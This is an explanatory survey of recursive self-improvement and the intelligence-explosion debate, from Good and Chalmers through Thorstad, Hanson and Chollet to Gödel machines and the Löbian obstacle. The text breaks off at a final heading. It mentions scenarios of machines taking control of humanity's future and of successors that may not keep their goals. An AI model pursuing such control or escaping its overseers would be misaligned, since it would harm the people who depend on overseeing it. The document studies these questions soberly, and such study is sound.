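# Recursive self-improvement: could AI that improves AI lead from AGI to rapid capability growth?

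## What is recursive self-improvement, and where did the idea come from?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. The term covers both systems that change themselves and systems that build successors. Many forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on RSI, because it could make each round of improvement larger or quicker than the last. Improvement could also slow down if each round is harder than the one before.

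The forecasts mostly concern the period between two levels of AI ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does roughly the full range of human cognitive work at about human level. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans, or than large organisations of humans, in nearly all cognitive work. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) roughly quantify superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner.

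Researchers call the transition from AGI to superintelligence the takeoff, and describe it as fast or slow depending on how long it takes. An intelligence explosion is a fast takeoff. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, which doesn't require anything to become infinite.

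### How a modern AI model is made

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Developers collect enormous amounts of text and other data, filter out the poor material and train the network on the rest. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This process, called pretraining, is repeated over trillions of fragments. It requires a great deal of computing power, or compute, and a training run can take three months or more.

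A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers refine it in a stage called post-training. They first train it on examples of instructions carried out well. Then they set it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. Over the past year, according to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have begun to match and overtake pretraining as the largest use of compute. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, but users can still get better results by letting the model reason at length before it answers, or by giving it search engines and other software tools.

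A much larger body of human work surrounds the training run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Researchers test most ideas on smaller models before risking a full run, and the computing power used for these tests is called experimental compute.

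AI could improve almost any of these steps. It can write and debug the training code, select or produce data, invent exercises for reinforcement learning and grade the answers, suggest changes to the network's design, run experiments, and help design chips. Some delays are harder to shorten, because a long training run still takes months and a chip factory takes years to build.

That difference in speed is why much of the recent debate concerns software, which here means algorithms, data and code. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can put a better AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware has to go through manufacturing and construction. A software-driven explosion would be an intelligence explosion that comes from better software while the stock of chips stays the same.

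### From automata to seed AI

The idea predates the technology. In December 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured at the University of Illinois on automata, which he described abstractly as machines assembled from simple parts. He discussed why machines that build other machines seem bound to produce simpler ones in each generation, when living things have evolved from simple ancestors into complicated descendants. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the things it makes. More generally, to build machine B, machine A seems to need a complete description of B plus rules for assembling it, so A should always be more complicated than B.

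Von Neumann resolved the puzzle by proposing a critical size. An automaton below that size can build only things simpler than itself, but a larger one can build others "of higher potentialities than itself", and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts. He also admitted that his claim was vague because nobody yet knew how to define complication, by which he meant something like the capacity to do difficult things. His argument, which appeared in print only in 1966, shows how complexity could grow from one generation to the next but includes no estimate of how fast.

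In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing suggested that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He said that machines would not die and could sharpen their thinking by talking to one another. He did not attribute this growth mainly to machines designing better machines.

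That step came from the statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", and Good thought human survival depended on building it early. Philosophers still dispute whether his conclusion follows from his premises, but most later versions of the argument keep his outline, including a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that added a timetable.

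Good's machine starts out superhuman, but in 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute, wrote about a "seed AI" that might start well below human level and grow, because it could alter its own architecture as well as learn new facts. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) lists "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons AI might very quickly pass the human level by a wide margin. The others included the option of adding hardware and the speed of transistors compared with neurons.

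The seed AI was a single program that worked on its own code. Today, a finished model usually helps a company's staff build the next model rather than rewriting its own parameters as it works, so the improvement loop runs through the company's code, data and chips. Genewein and colleagues therefore use "self" in a purely structural sense, with no further philosophical meaning, to say that the process acts on the thing that drives it.

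### Three meanings of the term

People disagree about whether RSI has already begun, partly because they define it differently. Under the loosest definition, any technology that helps to improve itself qualifies. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers to design better chips, and this has gone on for decades without explosive growth. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ in how much of the work each generation does in producing the next. A faster chip speeds up some of an engineer's tasks, but the engineer still has to do the rest. AI systems could replace people in a growing share of the tasks, so each advance would speed up more of the process than the last.

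A narrower definition requires AI to take part in AI research and development. By that standard, RSI has begun in a weak form, since AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

Anthropic uses the term much more strictly, to mean an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company wrote in 2026 that it had not reached that point and that the remaining gap was in judgement. It said its models carry out well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled people, but do far worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

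From here on, RSI means AI helping to make better AI, however much of the work humans still do. Anthropic's definition covers only the case where humans do none of the work, which "full automation" describes more clearly. Under the broader definition, it is easy to support the claim that RSI is under way, but knowing this is little help in predicting whether progress will accelerate. That depends on how much AI contributes and how much harder the research becomes.

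### How an AI system could improve its successors

The most familiar route to recursive self-improvement is better code and designs, including new network architectures, training methods and chip layouts. Genewein and colleagues compare this route to genetic evolution because a system's design, like a genome, determines how much ability the system can gain from a given amount of experience. Humans cannot quickly edit their own genes, whereas an AI system can edit code in seconds, so design changes might matter far more for AI than genetic change has for humans since the species appeared.

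A present-day example comes from Anthropic, which gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. Because the goal and the measure of success were fixed in advance, the results are evidence of how well the models carry out research, but hardly any evidence of how well they choose research problems.

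A system can also leave better data for its successors. Proofs, programs, worked solutions and software tools save them effort, as textbooks do for people, and Genewein and colleagues liken this to cultural evolution. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It searched ahead for stronger moves than its first choices, then trained on the results until it surpassed human players, with no change to its basic design.

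Current language models learn mathematics and coding in a similar way, by producing their own attempts and training on whether those attempts succeed. The method depends on a reliable check. A computer can test a program by running it, but testing a proposed drug takes a laboratory and time. When developers repeatedly train models on earlier models' output without such a check, quality can stagnate or decline.

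Recursive self-improvement could also come from specialisation among many agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. Division of labour frees resources, which the group can use to add members and specialise further, freeing more resources. Genewein and colleagues observe that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm for food, even with an excellent library.

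The nearest present-day example is an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. Several Claude agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Over 800 cumulative hours, the agents closed 97% of the gap between a poor and an ideal result; two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The experiment is also an imperfect example of specialisation. Most teams of agents today are copies of one general-purpose model with different instructions, and Genewein and colleagues judge that these teams' gains often come from working in parallel. It is an open question whether true specialisation will add much for AI.

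### Other ways from AGI to superintelligence

RSI is only one pathway from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. Developers might also keep scaling, with more compute, larger models and more data. Even if no single system surpassed human level, millions of copies running much faster than people could together amount to a superintelligence. Only scaling has a long enough record for forecasters to fit trends to, though they can't tell from that record how long the money, chips and energy will keep growing.

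Superintelligence might instead come from a new paradigm, such as an architecture or a way of learning very different from training large transformers, though nobody can forecast such discoveries with much confidence. It might also emerge from a collective of AGI agents, organised like a company or a market, that solves problems none of its members could solve alone. This overlaps with specialisation as a route of RSI, but a collective of fixed size can be very capable without improving, so it counts as RSI only if it uses its gains to improve further.

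The pathways can run at the same time and reinforce one another. For example, AI researchers might find the new paradigm or make scaling cheaper. Genewein and colleagues see no historical precedent on which to base a forecast of RSI, and they leave open everything from explosive growth to an early stall.

### Algorithmic efficiency and how fast it grows

Judging whether AI is speeding up AI progress requires a measure that separates better methods from bigger computers. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. If one model needs 900 units of compute and a later model reaches the same level with 300, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The measure also includes gains from better data, despite its name.

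Better methods have a similar effect to adding chips, so researchers often multiply the gains from both and call the result effective compute. Genewein and colleagues combine yearly growth of 1.5× in hardware performance per dollar, 2.5× in spending and 3× in algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold rise in effective compute each year.

The 3× is the least certain of those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2× to 6× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) bases its estimate on the falling price of running openly available models to reach a fixed benchmark score, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a direct comparison of models that reached earlier capabilities with less training compute. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held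 the data and the model's size constant, which removes much of what other studies count. The best guess by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, in the group's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is at the high end and is meant to include post-training.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with data and model size held constant | about 1.6× |
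| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models, after removing hardware gains | about 3× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Training compute for equal performance | 2× to 6× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparison of models | median about 10×, range 2× to 400× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | about 10×, 80% interval 2× to 50× |

AI training efficiency probably grows several-fold a year, but a more precise estimate would be misleading. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so a trend may rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that fivefold gain in a month implies a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year.

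The source of the measured gains is also uncertain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so growth of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Ho doubts that algorithms alone account for that gain, because the two designs are not very different, and suspects that better data explains much of it.

Scale may explain another part. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network they replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 6× in a very small run to 26× in one thirty times larger. The paper estimates that, on a logarithmic scale, the change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, and a better balance between model size and data accounts for most of the rest. These figures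 are far from secure because they extrapolate from small experiments to runs many thousands of times larger. If they are roughly right, a good part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas came from applying a few old ones on more and more chips, and a software-driven explosion would have to happen without that growth in chips.

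## Does it follow that a machine better at designing machines would set off an explosion?

In his 1965 paper, Good moved from one superhuman machine to an intelligence explosion in a couple of sentences. The inference is easier to check as a numbered argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
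4. If humans designed the first such machine, it can design a machine better than itself.
5. Its successor can design a still better machine, and so can every later one.
6. So machine intelligence will explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument is sound as far as step 4. A machine that can outdo every human designer can improve on anything humans designed, including itself. But Good defined ultraintelligence only by comparison with humans, so his definition doesn't guarantee that the successor can improve on its own design. That would require greater intelligence to bring greater design skill at every level, including levels far above the human one. An explosion also requires the improvements to come quickly and stay large, since ever-smaller improvements could continue forever without producing a machine much better than the first.

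### From AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), tried to fill these gaps. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long.
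2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage, a legal ban or a lack of interest. The timing is also loose, since "soon after" means within decades, although Chalmers thought "within years" would also be reasonable. If AI++ arrived thirty years after AI+, his conclusion would be true, but there would have been no intelligence explosion.

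Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relies on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction doesn't qualify, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software may not qualify either, because a more accurate copy would be closer to the original but not necessarily more intelligent. Machine learning does qualify, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

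The step from AI+ to AI++ is harder to defend. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose human intelligence is 1 and the best machine humans can build scores 1.1. If the thesis is true, that machine is at least 10% better than humans at designing intelligent systems, so it can build a machine that scores at least 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. The new machine can build one that scores 1.331, and so on without limit.

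### Why "each machine builds a better one" is not enough

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural threat to this argument. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still builds a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21.4% (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.214).

| Generation | Intelligence if every gain is 10% | Intelligence if each gain is half the last |
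|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 |

If the first generation gains 10% and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence has nearly stopped growing after five generations, at about 21% above its starting level. If every generation gains 10%, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation.

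However, shrinking gains don't always produce a ceiling. If successive gains were 10%, then a half, a third and a quarter of 10%, and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any level, but doubling would take more than 600 generations. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish and how long each generation takes.

Intelligence also has no agreed unit, so what counts as a 10% gain depends on the scale. If four successive machines score 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, each is ten times as intelligent as the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 0, 1, 2 and 3, so intelligence rises in equal steps. Chalmers accepts that almost any measure on which his argument works has a rescaled version on which it fails. He answers that the scale must fit an intuitive sense of intelligence well enough for a high score to mean something far beyond human ability.

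Chalmers also gives a version that doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence, only some capacity, such as programming skill, that grows at least in proportion when systems use it to build their successors. That capacity would explode, but the capacities most people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war, would explode too only if they rose along with programming skill or with the skill of building systems that have them. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a similar objection to current forecasts, arguing that automating AI research would not be sufficient for superintelligence. Chalmers expected enough capacities to be linked to make an explosion interesting. He thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation, because either people would choose not to build such systems or the systems would choose not to build successors.

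### What evidence is there that the gains would keep up?

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. If so, a 10% gain in design ability might well produce a gain of more than 10% in the next generation.

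The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement. The comparison also equates intelligence with design ability, but some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. And it isn't at all obvious that Turing's advantage in design was small, given what he designed. These objections seem decisive against the example, though the thesis could still be true.

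In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) offers a better framework for the question. He asks about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its gains in thinking ability to improve that ability again. His introductory example is the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, a number physicists call k. Because k was above 1, the reaction sustained itself, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. If k had been below 1, the reaction would have died out.

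The delay between rounds mattered as much as k. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived by-products, and the reaction depended on them. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, the delay is short for a software improvement that a system can use at once and long for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. If k is well below 1, self-improvement dies out. For example, if the return on work is the natural logarithm of the amount invested, investing 1,000 units returns about 6.9, and adding those 6.9 units to the next investment raises the return by less than 0.01. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually across the whole economy. If k is well above 1 and the delays are short, the result is an intelligence explosion.

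He expects an explosion, largely because of human evolution. The change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving the brain doesn't seem to have become steeply harder as evolution progressed. Natural selection also improved brains from outside, and its ability to do so stayed roughly constant. A system that improved itself would get better at making improvements, so it should make the same gains faster and faster. He predicts that a self-improving system will either stall early or improve explosively, with few cases in between.

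The fossil evidence is weaker than this makes it sound. Yudkowsky notes that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which could hide the fact that further gains were getting harder, and that engineers may not find the same things difficult as evolution did. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example also applies here, because the fossil record ends at human intelligence, where the forecast begins. At most, the record suggests that there was no barrier below the human level.

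### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. He grants, among other things, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that there is enough evidence for the accelerating growth.

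Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for an explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and still takes 20 years if the quantity doubles every two years. Many advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad points out that growth of this kind seldom lasts. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model of the trend predicted an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations now projects that the population will level off at about 11 billion.

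This is a strong argument against a thousandfold rise in intelligence, but a weaker one against an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. They define it as five years of AI progress compressed into six months, which requires a tenfold acceleration for only half a year.

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion, because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and showing that an explosion is physically possible isn't enough. Yudkowsky replies that the alternatives are claims too. Improving AI might become much harder just above human level, but he knows of no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply at that point. This is a reasonable reply, but the difficulty could also rise gradually all the way up, which wouldn't require a coincidence at human level.

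Thorstad expects research to become gradually harder. He compares it to fishing in a pond where people catch the slow fish near the surface first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad expects AIs doing research to run into the same problem because they would be fishing in the same pond.

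Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from chips. Human engineers produced this exponential growth with brains that never got faster. If the engineers had run on the chips, each doubling would have made them twice as fast. The first doubling would have taken eighteen months, the next nine, then 4.5, and chip speed would have reached infinity after 36 months. He doesn't believe those numbers, but he thinks they show why the rate of progress with human researchers is a poor guide to the rate with AI researchers.

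The history of chips gives this reply some support. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The research effort behind them rose eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. If researchers' output had grown as fast as transistor counts, it would easily have outpaced the rising difficulty. Progress can therefore accelerate despite falling research productivity, as long as researchers improve faster than the problems get harder.

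Thorstad doubts that researchers' output would grow in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

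Chess also shows that whether progress counts as exponential can depend on the choice of scale. Players' strength is usually measured by Elo rating, where a fixed gap in points means fixed odds of winning at any level. A steady rise in Elo points therefore keeps multiplying a program's odds against any given opponent, which could equally count as exponential progress. These figures are also about returns to computing power, and AI researchers could improve the algorithms too. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which was rated roughly 500 points higher while running on about a fifth of the computing power. But human programmers made that improvement, so it shows only that there was a lot of room for better software. None of this measures how much a better chess program or language model adds to AI research.

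The remaining reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole process gets only ten times faster, though that would still fit a decade of work into a year. Chips also can't shrink much further when their transistors are about ten atoms wide. Chalmers replies that human intelligence is unlikely to be near the physical limit and that known energy sources would probably last for many generations of AI+. That makes it more plausible that AI can go far beyond human ability, but it doesn't remove the delays.

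### One machine or a whole economy?

The economist Robin Hanson disputes a different claim, that one AI system could suddenly pull ahead of everyone else. He and Yudkowsky argued about this possibility, which they called "foom", on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky expected the rise to be local, meaning within one project, and fast, which he defined as taking "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*).

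Hanson's main example was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Hanson argued that if mutual improvement could ever carry a small group far ahead of the world, it should have done so here. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

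Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had too little of what he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. A better mouse helped the engineers a little but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI system could improve the thing that does the thinking. Hanson wrote that he wasn't sure he understood the idea, and didn't see why AI systems would build on their own successes more than human teams with tools do. They disagree about k. Recursivity is a reason AI's returns could be higher than Engelbart's, but it doesn't establish that they would be high enough for an explosion.

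*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a book passage in which Hanson repeats his case. He writes that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, and that high-level architecture has made only a modest difference to how well AI systems perform. He also thinks intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work, which, if right, counts directly against large returns from smarter AI researchers. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites support these claims less strongly than his wording suggests. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson adds that innovation mostly consists of many small advances, with an occasional larger one.

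The history of language models only partly fits this picture. The gains from replacing LSTMs with transformers suggest that one architecture can matter a great deal. But transformers soon spread to rival companies, so they didn't put one project far ahead of the rest.

According to *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expects the world economy to enter a transition to faster growth some time in the next few centuries if past trends continue. The transition would last about a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. His objections are much stronger against a takeover by one small project than against acceleration across many companies at once.

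### Can one mind improve itself without limit?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, questioned the whole idea of a self-improving mind in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, and that most human problem-solving ability is stored in language, books, tools and institutions. He concluded that a better brain in an unchanged environment would gain much less than Good supposed. Civilisation as a whole does improve itself, but Chollet thought scientific progress was roughly steady even as the resources going into it grew exponentially.

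Yudkowsky had already given a partial answer. Agriculture, science and computers came from people who could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. History therefore shows how far culture advanced while the brain stayed fixed, but an AI system could improve both. Today's models also learn from a large part of humanity's written record, so they don't have to rebuild the culture Chollet describes. His objection still applies to knowledge nobody has yet written down, because an AI system has to get that from experiments, and faster thinking does not always speed them up.

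Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether human-level ability would be enough for self-improvement without limit, an ability he calls universality. If people built an AI system as intelligent as themselves, it could presumably build another equally intelligent one, but it doesn't follow that either could build a better one. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never design a mind. Humans might also have a limit, though a higher one. Earlier attempts at programs that learn to improve themselves had all stalled.

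Hall nevertheless concludes that universality is possible, because the scientific community seems to have it. Individual scientists have limited memories, get stuck in their views and die, but science abandons old theories and continues. If people can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them. He infers that unlimited self-improvement would need many AI systems, each as capable as a research scientist, so takeoff would be slower than if a single machine could improve itself suddenly. Science is a doubtful example of accelerating improvement, though, because the number of scientists has grown along with its results. Even Yudkowsky suspects that in many fields exponentially growing investment produces only roughly constant progress each year.

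Some of Hall's reasons for expecting a slow takeoff now look weak. He predicted that the first human-level AI systems would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. A community of AIs doing research would also form quickly, since developers can run many copies of a trained model. In a 2016 comment on Muehlhauser's post, Hall recalled a prediction that has held up better. He had written that money and talent would pour into AI once it visibly worked, and that the results would attract still more, as happened in aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in France. That loop can speed up progress even if no machine improves itself.

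### What the argument leaves to measurement

Good's inference and its later versions make an explosion conceivable, but they don't establish how large the returns to self-improvement would be. Yudkowsky called this an open problem and proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns, so that historical data could rule some of the curves out. He warned against choosing one favourite precedent, such as chess, farming or Moore's law, because each involves a different kind of investment.

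Researchers can do some of this without a scale of intelligence, by measuring how much more research a company gets done with a better AI system and how much more research the next gain in algorithmic efficiency takes. Algorithmic efficiency is a useful measure because a doubling means the same thing at every level. If AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of finding further gains, the gains can build on one another, but if it grows more slowly, they shrink even though each system is better than the last. Finding out whether the gains carry over to medicine, politics or war requires separate tests in those fields.

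## Can a program improve itself, and what have theorems and working systems shown?

Some researchers have proved theorems about idealised self-improving machines, while others have built programs that change their own code and measured the results. The theorems mostly limit what a program can prove about its own improvements, not how much it can improve.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known idealised design in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work relied on mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

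The machine starts with two programs. A problem solver acts in the world and collects rewards, which are numbers that measure success. A proof searcher looks for improvements, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, the environment and the goal. The goal is usually to maximise the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then repeats a loop:

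1. The searcher generates a possible rewrite and tries to prove that making it now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone.
2. If it finds no proof, it tries other rewrites and other proofs.
3. If it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the searcher itself.

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite made in this way is "globally optimal", meaning that the machine could not expect to do better by waiting. The machine keeps searching while it waits, so the value of waiting already includes any better rewrite it might find later. The theorem assumes that the axioms don't lead to a contradiction.

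However, the theorem doesn't limit how long the first rewrite takes to find. The searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a much smaller share of its time. If the programming language had only two instructions, a program 100 instructions long would get about one part in 10^30 of the time. Schmidhuber's search is the fastest possible up to a constant factor, but that factor can be far too large for any real computer.

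Some improvements would be easy to prove, such as a quick change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's own routines. Most useful changes to a modern AI system are harder to prove useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on the underlying model's training and the agent's task. Nobody has axioms from which to prove which will happen, and the Gödel machine has remained a theoretical design.

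### What incompleteness and Löb's theorem rule out

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine will therefore miss any good rewrite whose benefit it can't prove. Schmidhuber replies that humans couldn't do much with such a rewrite either, but engineers often adopt changes without proof because they worked in tests, and a machine could do the same.

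A more awkward problem arises when a machine builds a successor that reasons as it does. The problem comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose a formal system T can prove the statement "if T proves P, then P is true". Löb's theorem implies that T can then prove P itself.

This means that if T is consistent, it can't prove that all its proofs are correct. Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. If T could prove that all its proofs are correct, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

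Suppose an AI system, A, takes only actions that it can prove safe in T, and is considering whether to build a more capable successor, B, which would follow the same rule.

1. A can't predict which actions B will choose, because B is more capable.
2. A therefore needs a general guarantee that if B proves an action safe in T, the action really is safe.
3. For each action, this guarantee has the form "if T proves P, then P is true".
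4. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe.

If an agent A can't certify the reasoning of an agent B that it builds, A would have to check B's possible actions one by one in advance, which defeats the purpose of building B. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the same difficulty affects a machine that rewrites itself, because it can't certify even the reasoning it used before the rewrite. Using a model based on formal logic, Fallenstein and Soares showed in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (2014) that simple approaches can leave an agent unable to justify even obviously safe rewrites. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

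There are several partial ways around this obstacle. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so A could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Other approaches make self-trust too easy. In the procrastination paradox, a machine has to press a button eventually, but it leaves the button to its successor because it has proved that the successor will make sure it gets pressed. Each successor reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.

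Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust* that the obstacle also doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, an observation they credit to Stuart Armstrong. They sketch a proof that an agent which picks its whole plan of action at once, to maximise expected utility, never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything in one calculation never has to trust a later version of itself whose choices it can't predict. Their more realistic results need stronger assumptions.

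None of these theorems limits how capable a successor can be. People have built chess programs that beat every human player without first proving that the programs' moves would be good. The Löbian obstacle matters more for safety, because a system that can't prove its successor will keep its goals has to either rely on weaker evidence or not build the successor.

### Yampolskiy's list of limits

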